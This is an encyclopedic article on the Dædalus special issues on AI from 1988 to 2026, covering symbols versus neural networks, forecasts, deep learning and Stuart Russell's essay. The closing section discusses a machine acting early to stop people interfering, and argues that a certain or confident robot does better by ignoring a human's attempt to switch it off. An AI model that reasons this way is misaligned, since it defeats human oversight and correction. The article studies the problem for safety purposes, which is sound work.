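# The Dædalus special issues on artificial intelligence, 1988 to 2026

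## The journal, and the state of AI before its first issue on the subject

*Dædalus* is the quarterly journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society founded in 1780 and based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each issue has one theme, and scholars from several disciplines write essays on it for readers outside their own field. Three issues have had artificial intelligence (AI) as their theme. "Artificial Intelligence" (Winter 1988) has fourteen essays in which AI researchers, brain scientists and philosophers disagree about how to build an intelligent machine and how much anyone had achieved so far. "AI & Society" (Spring 2022) covers the technical revival of the field and its effects on work, government, security and justice. It appeared six months before ChatGPT, as its guest editor, James Manyika of Google, recalls in *Introductory Notes* (2026). "AI & Science: What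 Is the Future of Discovery?" (Winter/Spring 2026), a double issue that Manyika also edited, collects thirty-three scientists' answers to the question in its title.

The American Academy of Arts & Sciences founded *Dædalus* in 1955 and made it a quarterly in 1958, according to the Academy's *About Dædalus*. The journal continues the volume numbering of the Academy's *Proceedings*, which ended under that title with volume 85, so the Winter 1988 issue is volume 117.

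*Dædalus* "publishes by invitation only", a rule printed on the masthead of its *On Science* (2003) and repeated in Dædalus (2025). An issue on AI therefore shows whom its editors wanted to hear from, and is a poor guide to how opinion was divided across the field.

MIT Press has published the journal for the Academy only since 2003. The masthead of the first AI issue, Daedalus' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), lists the Academy alone as publisher, but the press reprinted the essays the same year as a 311-page paperback, *The Artificial Intelligence Debate: False Starts, Real Foundations* (1988). In January 2021 the Academy made the journal open access, back to the first volume, so all three AI issues are free to read. Readers downloaded 133,000 essays from the press's website in 2020 and more than 450,000 in 2021, the Academy reported in *Dædalus Expands Readership Through Open Access*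 (2022).

### How the 1988 issue came about

Stephen Graubard, the journal's editor, put together the first AI issue without a guest editor, and he recounts its history in his preface to Daedalus. Herman Feshbach, a physicist and then the Academy's president, convened a small meeting to discuss what the issue might cover. A planning conference at the Academy's house then drew up the agenda. Participants wanted authors from several generations of researchers and insisted on including critics. Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, provided a grant and conference rooms, where the authors met to discuss early drafts. Graubard remembers the discussions as "animated and contentious", and he asks readers to treat the issue as a collection of dialogues. He also pressed the authors to write for people unfamiliar with the subject, with uneven success.

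The eighteen authors came from different fields and generations. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote his essay on mathematical logic. Seymour Papert of MIT had helped to shape the field in the 1960s, while W. Daniel Hillis, from a younger generation, built massively parallel computers. Gerald Edelman had won a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies before turning to the brain. Hilary Putnam, Daniel Dennett, Robert Sokolowski and Hubert Dreyfus were philosophers, and Sherry Turkle studied how people think about computers. All eighteen also sat on the issue's advisory board of twenty-eight. Allen Newell, a founder of the field and perhaps its most confident theorist, was on the board too but contributed no essay, so his ideas appear mostly in other people's accounts.

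Connectionism became the issue's main topic without anyone planning it. This was the 1980s name for the programme of explaining and building intelligence with neural networks, which are systems of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert recalls that at a planning meeting late in 1985 he knew research on connectionism was growing, but would not have believed that within two years it would be the central talking point wherever people discussed AI. Many of the contributors later chose to write about it. Their quarrel is hard to follow without knowing roughly what each side was building.

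### Symbols, rules and expert systems

Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. It began with the idea that the strings of bits inside a computer could stand for anything. Newell and Herbert Simon, then working at the Rand Corporation, had reached this conclusion by 1955, according to an essay in Daedalus by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer. One string might stand for a book, another for a table and a third for the relation "on". The program supplies rules, for instance that if one thing is on a second, and the second is on a third, then the first is above the third. By applying such rules, the machine can derive facts that nobody typed in.

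Newell and Simon later made this a claim about minds in general, the physical symbol system hypothesis. It holds that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". *Sufficient* means that a large enough symbol system, properly organised, can be generally intelligent. *Necessary* means that anything with general intelligence, including a human, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. The second claim is much bolder because it commits its holders to a view of how people think.

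Their first success was the Logic Theorist, which they wrote with J. C. Shaw and brought to the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College, where the field began. The program proved theorems, thirty-eight according to Manyika, from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It used heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing a promising next step, so it did not have to try every possible chain of reasoning. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than the original. The writer Pamela McCorduck adds in her Daedalus essay that Russell was delighted, and that *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* declined an article on the proof that listed the program as a co-author.

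Rules of thumb can narrow a search only so much. If a proof takes twenty steps and ten moves are possible at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences to consider. A heuristic that rules out half the moves at every step still leaves 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. This growth is called the "combinatorial explosion", and by Manyika's account, it was clear by the 1970s that general problem solvers could not cope with the complexity of real scientific fields.

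AI researchers had already begun to build narrower programs called expert systems, which apply hand-written rules to a limited field such as medical diagnosis. One of the first was DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan started in 1965. It used chemists' rules of thumb to work out what molecule could have produced the data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks a chemical sample into fragments and measures their masses. Its successor, Meta-DENDRAL, used such data to infer new rules about where molecules break.

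By 1984 companies were selling expert systems. *Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson 1984) describes McCarthy at a terminal in the exhibition hall of the field's annual convention, where Teknowledge and IntelliCorp were showing some of the first commercial AI products. It was also becoming clear that getting rules from experts was slow and expensive, and that programs with hand-written rules failed on cases their authors had not foreseen. Manyika dates the stall to the late 1980s, when the *Dædalus* authors were writing. Graubard reports broad agreement among them that expert systems were a technological breakthrough, but much less agreement that the systems had added anything to science.

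### Neural networks and the one-layer limit

The rival approach starts from the brain. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that when two neurons are active together, the connection between them grows stronger, so that a mass of neurons could learn. Two years later Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built a machine based on this idea that simulated a rat in a maze. Frank Rosenblatt took up the idea with the perceptron, an early learning network that Manyika dates to 1957. Rosenblatt thought it would be very hard to write down intelligent behaviour as rules, and easier to build a network that learned to tell patterns apart and then study what it did.

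In Papert's description, each unit in these networks receives signals from other units or from sensors. It multiplies each signal by a weight, the strength of that connection, and adds up the results. The sum determines how active the unit becomes and what it passes on. The network learns by changing these weights. Nobody writes rules into it, and after training, a given piece of knowledge may not be stored in any single place.

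In a one-layer perceptron, the inputs feed directly into the output, with no other adjustable units in between. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines can and cannot do. By 1970, research on them had dwindled to a few poorly funded projects, and the 1988 authors disagree about how much the book was to blame. Nobody disputes the mathematics, and its best-known example requires only school algebra.

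Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). The task is to say yes when exactly one of them is on. Programmers call this "exclusive or", or XOR. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ says yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than some threshold t, and otherwise says no. Each of the four possible inputs puts a condition on the three numbers:

| x₁ | x₂ | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
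| 0 | 0 | no | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is zero or more, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. But the last row requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ t. No weights and threshold can meet all four conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

If the four inputs are drawn as the corners of a square, a single unit corresponds to a straight line that separates the yes answers from the no answers. In XOR the two yes corners are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the two no corners.

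XOR is the smallest case of parity, the problem of determining whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. Minsky and Papert studied a richer perceptron than the single unit above, with an output unit that weighs the results of many small fixed tests on the input. They showed that even this machine needs an impractically large number of tests to compute parity over a large image. It has similar trouble determining whether a figure is all in one piece, although a small one-layer perceptron can easily distinguish triangles from squares.

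### Hidden units, backpropagation and Exor

The solution is to add units between the input and the output. Engineers call them hidden units, because they neither receive the input directly from outside nor give the final answer. Two are enough for XOR. Unit A comes on when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 0.5, so it detects at least one active input. Unit B comes on when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are active. The output unit gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1, and comes on when the total is greater than 0.5.

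| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | A − B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The output unit can still only draw a straight line, but it now receives the hidden units' outputs instead of the points of the original square. The hidden units have moved the two yes cases to the same point (A on, B off), and a line can separate that point from the others.

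Here a person chose the weights. It is harder to get a network to learn them. When a one-layer network makes a mistake, the error at the output shows directly which way to move each weight. But the training data don't give a correct value for a hidden unit, so it is not obvious how much of the error is due to that unit.

Backpropagation solves this by working backward from the network's error to adjust every connection. Each unit needs a smooth response instead of an abrupt threshold, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. If the network's output is y and the right answer is d, the error can be measured as E = ½(y − d)². Calculus gives δ, the rate at which E changes with the total signal entering the output unit. For the connection from hidden unit j to the output, the slope of the error is δ times the activity of j. One layer further back, multiplying δ by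 the weight of that connection and by the steepness of j's response gives the rate at which E changes with the total signal entering j. Multiplying this rate by an input gives the slope for the connection from that input to j. The procedure then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats with another example. It can get stuck at a setting that no small change improves, even though better weights exist. In the 1980s David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used it to train networks with hidden units, and by 1989 Yann LeCun was applying it to handwritten zip codes.

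In *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), which became the connectionists' manifesto, Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues reported a small simulated network that learned XOR (Papert calls it Exor). In each training cycle, the network received one of the four input pairs and a signal indicating whether its answer was right. It needed 2,232 cycles, or 558 for each pair if all four came up equally often.

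Papert saw two ways to take this. An admirer could point out that the network had learned something a one-layer machine cannot do, and a sceptic could answer that it had needed more than two thousand lessons for a task any programmer would find trivial. Papert thought it more useful to ask why this particular task took so many lessons. XOR combines two easier tasks, recognising one-zero and recognising zero-one, and a single unit can do either alone. (For the first, weights of 1 and −1 with a threshold of 0.5 will do.) The difficulty lies in making one network do both. He and Minsky had proved that for perceptrons, in certain situations, a combined task can be harder than its parts by an arbitrarily large factor. He complained that the connectionists assumed their new networks would avoid this added difficulty, when nobody had proved it and Exor itself showed a mild case of it.

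## The 1988 issue: minds, brains and forecasts

The fullest history of the dispute between symbols and networks in the 1988 issue is *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by two outsiders, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. Hubert Dreyfus had taught philosophy at MIT in the mid-1960s and joined the argument over AI there. He predicted that the symbolic approach would run into trouble, and by 1988 it had. The Dreyfuses explained why the field had backed symbols over networks, and then asked whether networks would do any better.

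Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus began with Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, which they took to be an old philosophical idea in a new form. Hobbes had written that reason "is nothing but reckoning". Leibniz wanted an alphabet of human thoughts, from which a thinker could assemble every complex concept. The young Ludwig Wittgenstein described a world of independent atomic facts, which the mind pictures piece by piece. All of them assumed that to understand a subject is to have a theory of it, a set of basic elements and the rules that relate them. Newell and Simon turned that assumption into a research programme that could fail.

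### Why symbols won by 1970

The winners said they had won because networks didn't work. Dreyfus and Dreyfus called this an illusion of hindsight, because the two camps had looked much alike. Both had early successes and oversold them. Simon announced in 1958 that there were now "machines that think, that learn and that create", and by 1959 Rosenblatt was calling the perceptron the first machine capable of original ideas. Critics made the same complaint about both camps. Minsky and Papert wrote in 1969 that perceptrons did well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly on harder ones. A few years later James Lighthill, reviewing AI for Britain's Science Research Council, blamed the combinatorial explosion for similar disappointments with symbolic programs.

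Yet only the network researchers lost their funding. The immediate cause was *Perceptrons*, which Minsky and Papert began circulating in draft around 1965, while their laboratory was competing with perceptron projects for support. Their theorems covered one-layer machines. The mathematical chapters left out Rosenblatt's work on machines with more layers, including an early method for sending errors backward through them. In the conclusion, they called the multilayer case an important research problem but also gave their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", which almost everyone took as a proven result.

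The brothers offered two reasons for this. The first was a shared hostility to holism, the idea that a network's knowledge lies in whole patterns of activity and cannot be split into meaningful parts. Minsky and Papert admitted to a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel it. The second was a judgement about which problems mattered. A perceptron needed a great deal of calculation to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones, while symbolic programs seemed to prove theorems with ease. Researchers who thought of reasoning as the essence of intelligence, and of pattern recognition as a lesser skill, therefore backed the theorem provers. The charge of prejudice against holism is hard to test. The point about pattern recognition still looks sound, since experts in any field, including logic, depend on recognising what kind of situation they are in. Image recognition was also where deep learning first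 outperformed other methods, after 2012.

### Know-how without a theory

The essay's central argument comes from Martin Heidegger and the later Wittgenstein, who had turned against his own early work. Wittgenstein asked what the simple parts of a chair are and concluded that the question has no absolute answer. A joiner and a furniture mover would divide the chair differently because they want different things from it. Heidegger's example was a hammer. Someone using one exercises a skill in a setting of other tools, purposes and social roles, without needing to hold either in mind as a list of facts.

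This is a problem for symbolic AI because a program needs elements that mean the same thing in every context. If people pick out elements to suit their purposes, those elements lose what made them useful when the purposes are removed. Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, had tried to spell out everyday understanding as a system of beliefs and rules. After twenty-five years he was still adding to it, and at seventy-five he called the work an "infinite task". Dreyfus and Dreyfus saw Minsky starting the same task in 1973 with "frames", data structures for stereotyped situations such as a child's birthday party. A frame has fixed facts at the top and slots below, which hold default values until the program receives more specific information. Husserl had similarly separated the features an object must have from those one merely expects.

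AI's own record seemed to repeat his experience. From 1955 to 1965 researchers looked for general methods of search. In the next decade they built "microworlds", small artificial domains such as the table of toy blocks in Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which obeyed typed English commands. They hoped to enlarge these domains and join them. The brothers replied that domains such as business or the theatre are not self-contained, because people understand each against a shared everyday background. Since the mid-1970s the field had directly faced the commonsense knowledge problem, the difficulty of giving a machine the everyday understanding that people take for granted. The brothers thought this problem had stopped all theoretical progress for a decade. Winograd had lost faith in AI and was teaching Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford.

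Researchers kept going because they believed people had solved the problem, so a solution had to exist. The brothers doubted that people had solved it. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years may just learn to recognise typical cases and respond to them. Trying to write this skill down as physics produces either rules that take further common sense to apply or formulas too complicated for any child to be using. The brothers thought there might be no theory of everyday physics to find.

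McCarthy's essay takes the opposite view, that a machine should store general truths as logical sentences and deduce what to do from them, because a fact written this way can serve many programs and purposes. In ordinary logic, adding facts never removes a conclusion, so he proposed extensions that would let a program assume a boat can cross the river until it learns of a leak.

In *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, which discusses another book, McCarthy (1988) objected that philosophers had never shown that common sense cannot be formalised. He named Wittgenstein as the chief offender. He wrote that showing something is impossible requires proving theorems, as Gödel and Turing did.

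He was right that the philosophers had no proof, and they still have none. A theory of common sense may still exist. But the Dreyfus argument was the better guide to engineering. Large language models learned from text to answer everyday questions about spilt water and birthday parties, without anyone first writing down a theory of either.

### What a trained network has learned

The brothers did not expect networks to succeed, and wrote that network modelling might only be getting "a deserved chance to fail". But they thought it had one advantage over other approaches, since it did not depend on having a theory of every domain. Their evidence was a network that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships without giving it information about features such as generation or nationality. After training, a few hidden units corresponded roughly to such features, but most had no meaning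 that anyone could name. With some other random starting weights, the network seemed to learn the same relationships without using those features.

An observer can always define a unit's "feature" as the set of inputs that switches it on, and give it a name. Dreyfus and Dreyfus answered that such names would not amount to a theory, because when the network learns one more association, its weights shift and some units respond to different sets of inputs. The names described a stage in the network's training, not the structure of family life. W. Daniel Hillis reported a similar difficulty in Dædalus. His simulation of evolution had bred efficient programs for sorting numbers, but he did not understand in detail how they worked, and he expected the same of any mind that emerged this way.

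Researchers have since spent years working to interpret networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the AI company Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards safety work that could be useful within about eighteen months. Google DeepMind's team had already given up what Smith (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, called "ambitious reverse-engineering". Meanwhile, the need for interpretability has grown. Lindsey added that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading what they write.

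Nearly forty years later, nobody can read a theory of the world out of a large network, but human concepts are easier to find in one than the 1988 essay suggests. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved "lens" that translates activity in a model's middle layers into words. It estimates how small changes in that activity would affect the model's later output, averaging over many positions in text. Some positions give very noisy results, so the new version sorts the activity into clusters, fits a separate estimate to each, and largely discards those that translate poorly into words. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier lens did, although the researchers still have to filter out spurious words. The lens uses a whole layer's activity at once, which may be why it finds concepts that inspecting single units would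 miss. The brothers were right to doubt that the parts of a network would explain it, but too quick to suggest that what it had learned would be foreign to us.

### Generalising without a body

Dreyfus and Dreyfus's deepest doubt about networks concerned generalisation. An intelligent network has to treat new inputs as it treated examples of the same type, but the examples alone don't determine what counts as the same type. The sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if the rule is doubling, and with 7 if the gaps grow by one. When a network gives an unexpected answer, one can say either that it failed to generalise or that it was following a different rule. Designers avoid this problem by choosing an architecture that allows only certain rules, so that only one rule fits once there are enough examples. Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that the designer has then decided which generalisations are sensible.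 The network works in the context the designer had in mind, but human intelligence consists largely in generalising appropriately when the context changes.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus concluded that a network might need the size, structure and initial connections of a human brain to share our sense of what is appropriate. It might also have to share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a body that can be hurt. Hillis disagreed. He argued that senses and limbs were clearly important for evolving and using intelligence, but that this didn't make them necessary for thought. He thought it might be more productive to presume them unnecessary until someone showed otherwise.

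Language models have no bodies and no hunger, yet they generalise well enough to hold a conversation on almost any subject, which strongly supports Hillis. The brothers could fairly reply that the models get their sense of what matters from text written by people who do have bodies. Their narrower argument, that a set of examples can fit more than one rule, applies well to a current problem. Alignment training, which is meant to give a model the values its makers intend, "often generalizes poorly", according to Lindsey. Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, although the trainers meant their examples to teach a general disposition.

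### Papert's defence

Papert's essay in *Dædalus* told the history of the field as a version of Snow White, with himself and Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill neural networks. He admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons* and that he and Minsky thought money and effort were being wasted on misguided applications, but he denied that they had tried to end the research. He said that more than half the book reported surprising things that perceptrons *can* do, and that he and Minsky had moved on from asking whether networks were good to asking what they were good for. An endnote by the Dreyfus brothers partly supports him, noting that Minsky went on lecturing about networks at MIT and assigning theses on them. The book's judgement that multilayer machines were a sterile subject is harder to excuse, and Papert's essay doesn't discuss it.

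Papert blamed the damage on the whole field's habit of searching for one mechanism behind all intelligence. Newell thought he had nearly found it in a kind of rule-based program, and the connectionists hoped to find it in networks. In such a field, people take a proof that networks are bad at some tasks as proof that they are bad in general. Papert thought both camps were making the same mistake. All animals share the chemistry that began life, but it doesn't explain why tigers have stripes. Likewise, a mechanism common to falling in love and playing chess wouldn't explain the differences between them.

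His warning about size was more specific. Connectionist theory might be "built on quicksand", he wrote, because every demonstration was a toy problem and no analysis showed that performance would hold up on realistic ones. He expected networks to scale very badly. The success of deep learning after 2012 proved him wrong, though he was right that nobody in 1988 could have shown that networks would scale well. His hostility to universal mechanisms has held up only in part. He didn't foresee that one family of learning methods would cover language, images and mathematics. But knowing that a model is a network trained by backpropagation doesn't explain why it gave a particular answer, and interpretability researchers are still working on that.

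### Has AI taught us anything about the mind?

Hilary Putnam was more interested in whether AI had taught anyone anything important about the mind than in which camp would win, and he was inclined to say it had not. He classed the field as a branch of engineering and described its celebrated expert systems as fast database searchers. He recalled a famous researcher boasting of machines that understood children's stories. Putnam knew the program and pointed out that someone had to revise it for each new story.

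He also gave reasons to expect slow progress. Evolution works like a tinker with a shop full of spare parts, so human intelligence may consist of a vast number of separate tricks, with no "Master Program" behind them. Induction, the step from observed cases to new ones, also depends on a lot of knowledge we take for granted. Suppose that nobody who has ever entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. We don't conclude that an Inuit speaker would lose the language at the door, presumably because we know people don't forget languages that way. A machine would need this background knowledge too, along with an enormous amount more.

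Putnam saw two ways to give a machine background knowledge. Programmers could write it all down, which would take generations and might produce only a gigantic expert system. Or the machine could learn it from people, as a child does. He thought this second project was the one that deserved the name "artificial intelligence". The machine would have to understand natural language, and perhaps have a general method of learning that worked on any topic. Putnam knew of nobody with an interesting idea about such a method, and he wrote that the time for a Dædalus issue on AI would be when somebody had one.

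Daniel Dennett replied in the same issue that Putnam had left out a possibility between an elegant system and a chaos of tricks. The mind might be a gadget, with some orderly parts and some improvised ones, like most things that evolution produces. Dennett argued that the way to study a gadget is to build versions of it. Philosophers' thought experiments seldom surprise them, but AI researchers are often surprised because their programs have to run and frequently don't. When philosophers trust argument to tell them what is impossible, the AI researcher's answer, in Dennett's summary, is "Build it and see."

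Dennett's test case was Cyc, which Putnam's first option described almost exactly. Cyc was Douglas Lenat's project to enter by hand the everyday knowledge that an encyclopedia takes for granted, a job estimated to take person-centuries. Dennett conceded that most leading AI researchers shared Putnam's low opinion of it. As an example of what AI had given philosophy, he offered the new problem of how a thinker brings the right piece of knowledge to mind at the right moment, out of everything it knows. Philosophers had hardly noticed that this was difficult until programmers tried to make machines do it. Putnam added a footnote denying that he had ever claimed to prove AI impossible.

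Dennett's method settled more than the arguments did. Lenat worked on Cyc until his death in 2023 without producing the general reasoner he wanted. Putnam's second route succeeded, though the machines learned mostly by reading rather than through the conversation he had imagined. They used the kind of topic-neutral learning that he could not see anyone developing, although the connectionists in the same issue were already working with an early form of it. He did allow that theorem proving might be within reach, and the AI proofs of 2026 show he was right. Putnam's original question is still fair. Engineers have built such machines but can see only part of how they work inside, so they have learned less about minds from them than Dennett might have hoped.

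### Waltz's forecast, checked

David Waltz, a computer scientist at Brandeis University and the company Thinking Machines, estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power. He started from his company's Connection Machine, which cost $4 million and had up to 65,536 small processors working in parallel. It could process about 3.6 × 10¹² bits a second. Waltz took his figures for the brain from another contributor, the mathematician Jacob Schwartz. By those figures, one machine fell short of the brain by a factor of twenty million, and five machines, costing $20 million, fell short by a factor of four million. The Pentagon's research agency was aiming for a thousandfold gain in computing power per decade. At that rate the smaller gap would take about twenty-two years to close, and Waltz forecast that it would close by 2012.

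Memory would take longer. He estimated the brain's capacity at 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes, or 40 million gigabytes. Two gigabytes cost about $1 million, so that much memory would have cost $20 trillion, roughly ten times the US national debt. Prices had to fall by a factor of a million to bring this down to $20 million. They had been falling tenfold every five years, and at that rate it would take thirty years, until 2017.

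Computers fell far short of the processing target. Titan, the world's fastest supercomputer at the end of 2012, cost nearly $100 million and performed about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second. At 64 bits per operation, this was about a sixtieth of Waltz's figure for the brain, for five times his price.

Waltz's forecast for memory was closer. His target works out at 50 cents a gigabyte. Sozinov, in *DDR4 now costs 8.6× more than it did 10 years ago*, gives the price of a common one-gigabyte chip as $25, which implies a price of about $2.90 a decade earlier, close to the date Waltz was forecasting for.

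| | Price per gigabyte | Cost of 40 million gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz's starting point, 1988 | $500,000 | $20 trillion |
| Waltz's forecast for 2017 | $0.50 | $20 million |
| Actual price, about ten years ago | $2.90 | $116 million |
| Recent price | $25 | $1 billion |

He was off by a factor of six, or about three after allowing for inflation, which is impressive for a thirty-year forecast of a millionfold change. He assumed that prices would fall tenfold every five years, and they took about five and a half. He did not foresee that they might rise. Demand from AI has driven the current surge, which the computer scientist Daniel Lemire describes as a historical anomaly, according to TechSpot's *Memory prices have erased 20 years of progress in a single year* (2026). In *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) found that the price of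 a 64-gigabyte set of memory modules had risen from $240 to at least $1,300 in a year.

In a footnote, Waltz added that disks and other mass storage would be cheap enough well before 2017. He was right, as hard disks had by then sold for less than 50 cents a gigabyte for years. Even solid-state drives, which cost more, now meet his budget. Burke and colleagues paid $390 for a four-terabyte drive in 2024 and found the same model at $1,100 in 2026. Ten thousand of them would hold Waltz's 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes and cost $3.9 million at the old price or $11 million at the new one.

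The weakest number in the forecast was the size of the brain. In the same issue, Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, estimated that an intelligent machine might need only 10⁹ bits, give or take a factor of a hundred. He based this on memory experiments suggesting that people commit no more than a few bits a second to long-term memory. His figure is about 300 million times smaller than Waltz's. A language model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which is far more than Hillis's estimate and a twenty-thousandth of Waltz's.

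Waltz thought that hardware would be the easy part and that the software would take until well after 2017. He argued that no team could write a mind by hand, because adding programmers to a project does not speed it up, so the machine would have to learn most of its structure from experience. He expected machines to absorb "book knowledge quite readily" from digital encyclopedias and texts. All of these predictions were close to what happened. But he thought it very unlikely that a large network with random connections could learn the organisation of a whole mind, since infants and calves are born with so much already in place. Engineers do choose a language model's architecture in advance, but its weights start out random.

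## The 2022 issue: AI and society

*Getting AI Right* (Manyika, 2022) introduced the second *Dædalus* issue on AI, thirty-four years after the first. In it, Manyika quoted Putnam's advice that the journal wait for a general method of machine learning before giving an issue to AI. Machine learning had since succeeded, so Manyika saw no need to repeat the old debates. He wanted to record how far the technology had come and how its growing use was affecting society. He also asked, "How much about AI is really about us?"

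Manyika had trained a neural network as an undergraduate in Zimbabwe in 1989, and he joined Google shortly before the issue appeared. He told Struntz (2022), in *A Conversation with James Manyika on "AI & Society"*, that he had looked for authors at the frontier of their fields who held different views, and had kept inviting them until there was no more room. The pandemic prevented the authors from meeting, and he envied the 1988 authors for having been able to argue at Los Alamos.

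Dædalus' *AI & Society* (2022) contains twenty-five essays by thirty authors, arranged in ten groups. Five groups cover the technology's history, its hardware and software, vision and robots, language, and what people can learn about human nature from the machines. The other five cover justice, the economy, national security, law and government. Most of the authors were academics, but Jeffrey Dean and Blaise Agüera y Arcas worked at Google, Kevin Scott at Microsoft and Mira Murati at OpenAI. Some were former officials, including Ash Carter, who had been US secretary of defense. Few people outside the companies had used the newest language models, so readers had to rely largely on the companies' own staff to learn what the models could do. About six months later, ChatGPT let anyone try one.

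### Why deep learning took off

In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) recalls writing an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training a neural network with sixty-four processors at once. He was convinced that networks only needed more computing power. He was right that they needed more, but he badly underestimated how much. Networks began to do well on hard problems only when they had about a million times the power of a 1990 computer.

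Dean credits Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, with making such power available from about 2008. But doubling every eighteen months from 1990 to 2008 gives a factor of about 4,000, which cannot have been enough by itself. Much of the rest came from graphics processors, chips designed to draw images, which do many simple calculations at once. They suit neural networks because the weighted sums for a whole layer of units can be computed by multiplying a grid of numbers by a list. In 2008 Rajat Raina and colleagues ran some learning algorithms up to 72.6 times faster on a graphics processor than on the best ordinary processor. Multiplying the two factors gives about 300,000, and using several chips together can make up the rest.

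Engineers then found that networks work well with less precise arithmetic. Many scientific calculations need 32 or 64 bits for each number, but engineers can usually train a network with 16 and run it with 8 or even 4. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a chip for running trained networks, used 8-bit numbers and was ten to a hundred times better than other processors of its day in speed and in work per watt.

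Free software mattered too. Programs such as Theano (2010), Google's TensorFlow (2015) and PyTorch (2016) automatically calculate the slopes that backpropagation needs, so researchers can try new designs without doing the calculus by hand. By 2018 researchers were posting more than thirty-two times as many machine learning papers online as in 2009. Dean says less about data, which Manyika considers just as important. The internet supplied more text and pictures than anyone could have collected in 1988.

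Dean hoped that engineers would build a single model for millions of tasks. To reduce computation, it would use only a small part of itself for each example, perhaps two or three "experts" out of 2,048. Many large language models now have this design, and people use one model for translation, programming and medical questions.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the field has pursued success without asking what would happen if it succeeded. *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) describes the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and it finds the actions most likely to achieve it. This works for Go, where winning is all that matters. Outside games, people can't list everything they care about, and a capable machine may sacrifice whatever they leave out. It may also act early to stop people from interfering,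 since that would make it less likely to achieve its objective. None of this requires the machine to be conscious or to have goals of its own. Russell compares the designers to people granted three wishes by a genie, who always use the third to undo the first two.

He doubts that anyone will stop building such machines, because the potential economic gain is too large. If general-purpose AI gave everyone on Earth a comfortable Western standard of living, world output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5%, an extra $674 trillion a year forever would be worth about $13.5 quadrillion today.

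His alternative is a machine whose task is to satisfy human preferences without knowing for certain what they are. He describes this as an assistance game with two players, a person who knows what she wants and a robot that has to find out. The robot begins with a probability for each set of preferences she might have. It revises these probabilities as it observes her choices, requests and commands. She can also act in ways meant to teach it what she wants.

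An example shows why such a robot would let the person stop it. Suppose it is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −12 to her, and only she knows which.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −12 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and let her decide | +10 | 0 | +5 |

Deferring is best because she allows the action only when it helps her. The same holds for other numbers. If U is the action's unknown value, deferring is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than either zero or the average of U. So a robot that cares only about her preferences never does worse by letting her switch it off, as long as she knows what she wants and chooses accordingly.

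This protection weakens as the robot learns. Once it is certain that the action is worth +10, her permission adds nothing. If she also makes the wrong choice one time in ten, deferring is worth only 9, and the robot does better by ignoring her. Russell concedes part of this. When no further evidence about her wishes is available, the robot can average over the remaining possibilities, which leaves it with a fixed objective again. It is then a standard-model machine and keeps any mistake in its original probabilities. The proof that such robots benefit people also depends on assumptions about those probabilities, and nobody knows how to guarantee them for a real system. This objection is serious because it applies to the most capable machines, which Russell most wants to control.

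Russell lists other difficulties himself. People make mistakes, so a robot that watched someone lose at chess might conclude that she wanted to lose. Preferences change, and a robot could make its job easier by gradually changing them. The robot also has to weigh the wishes of many people, some of them malicious.

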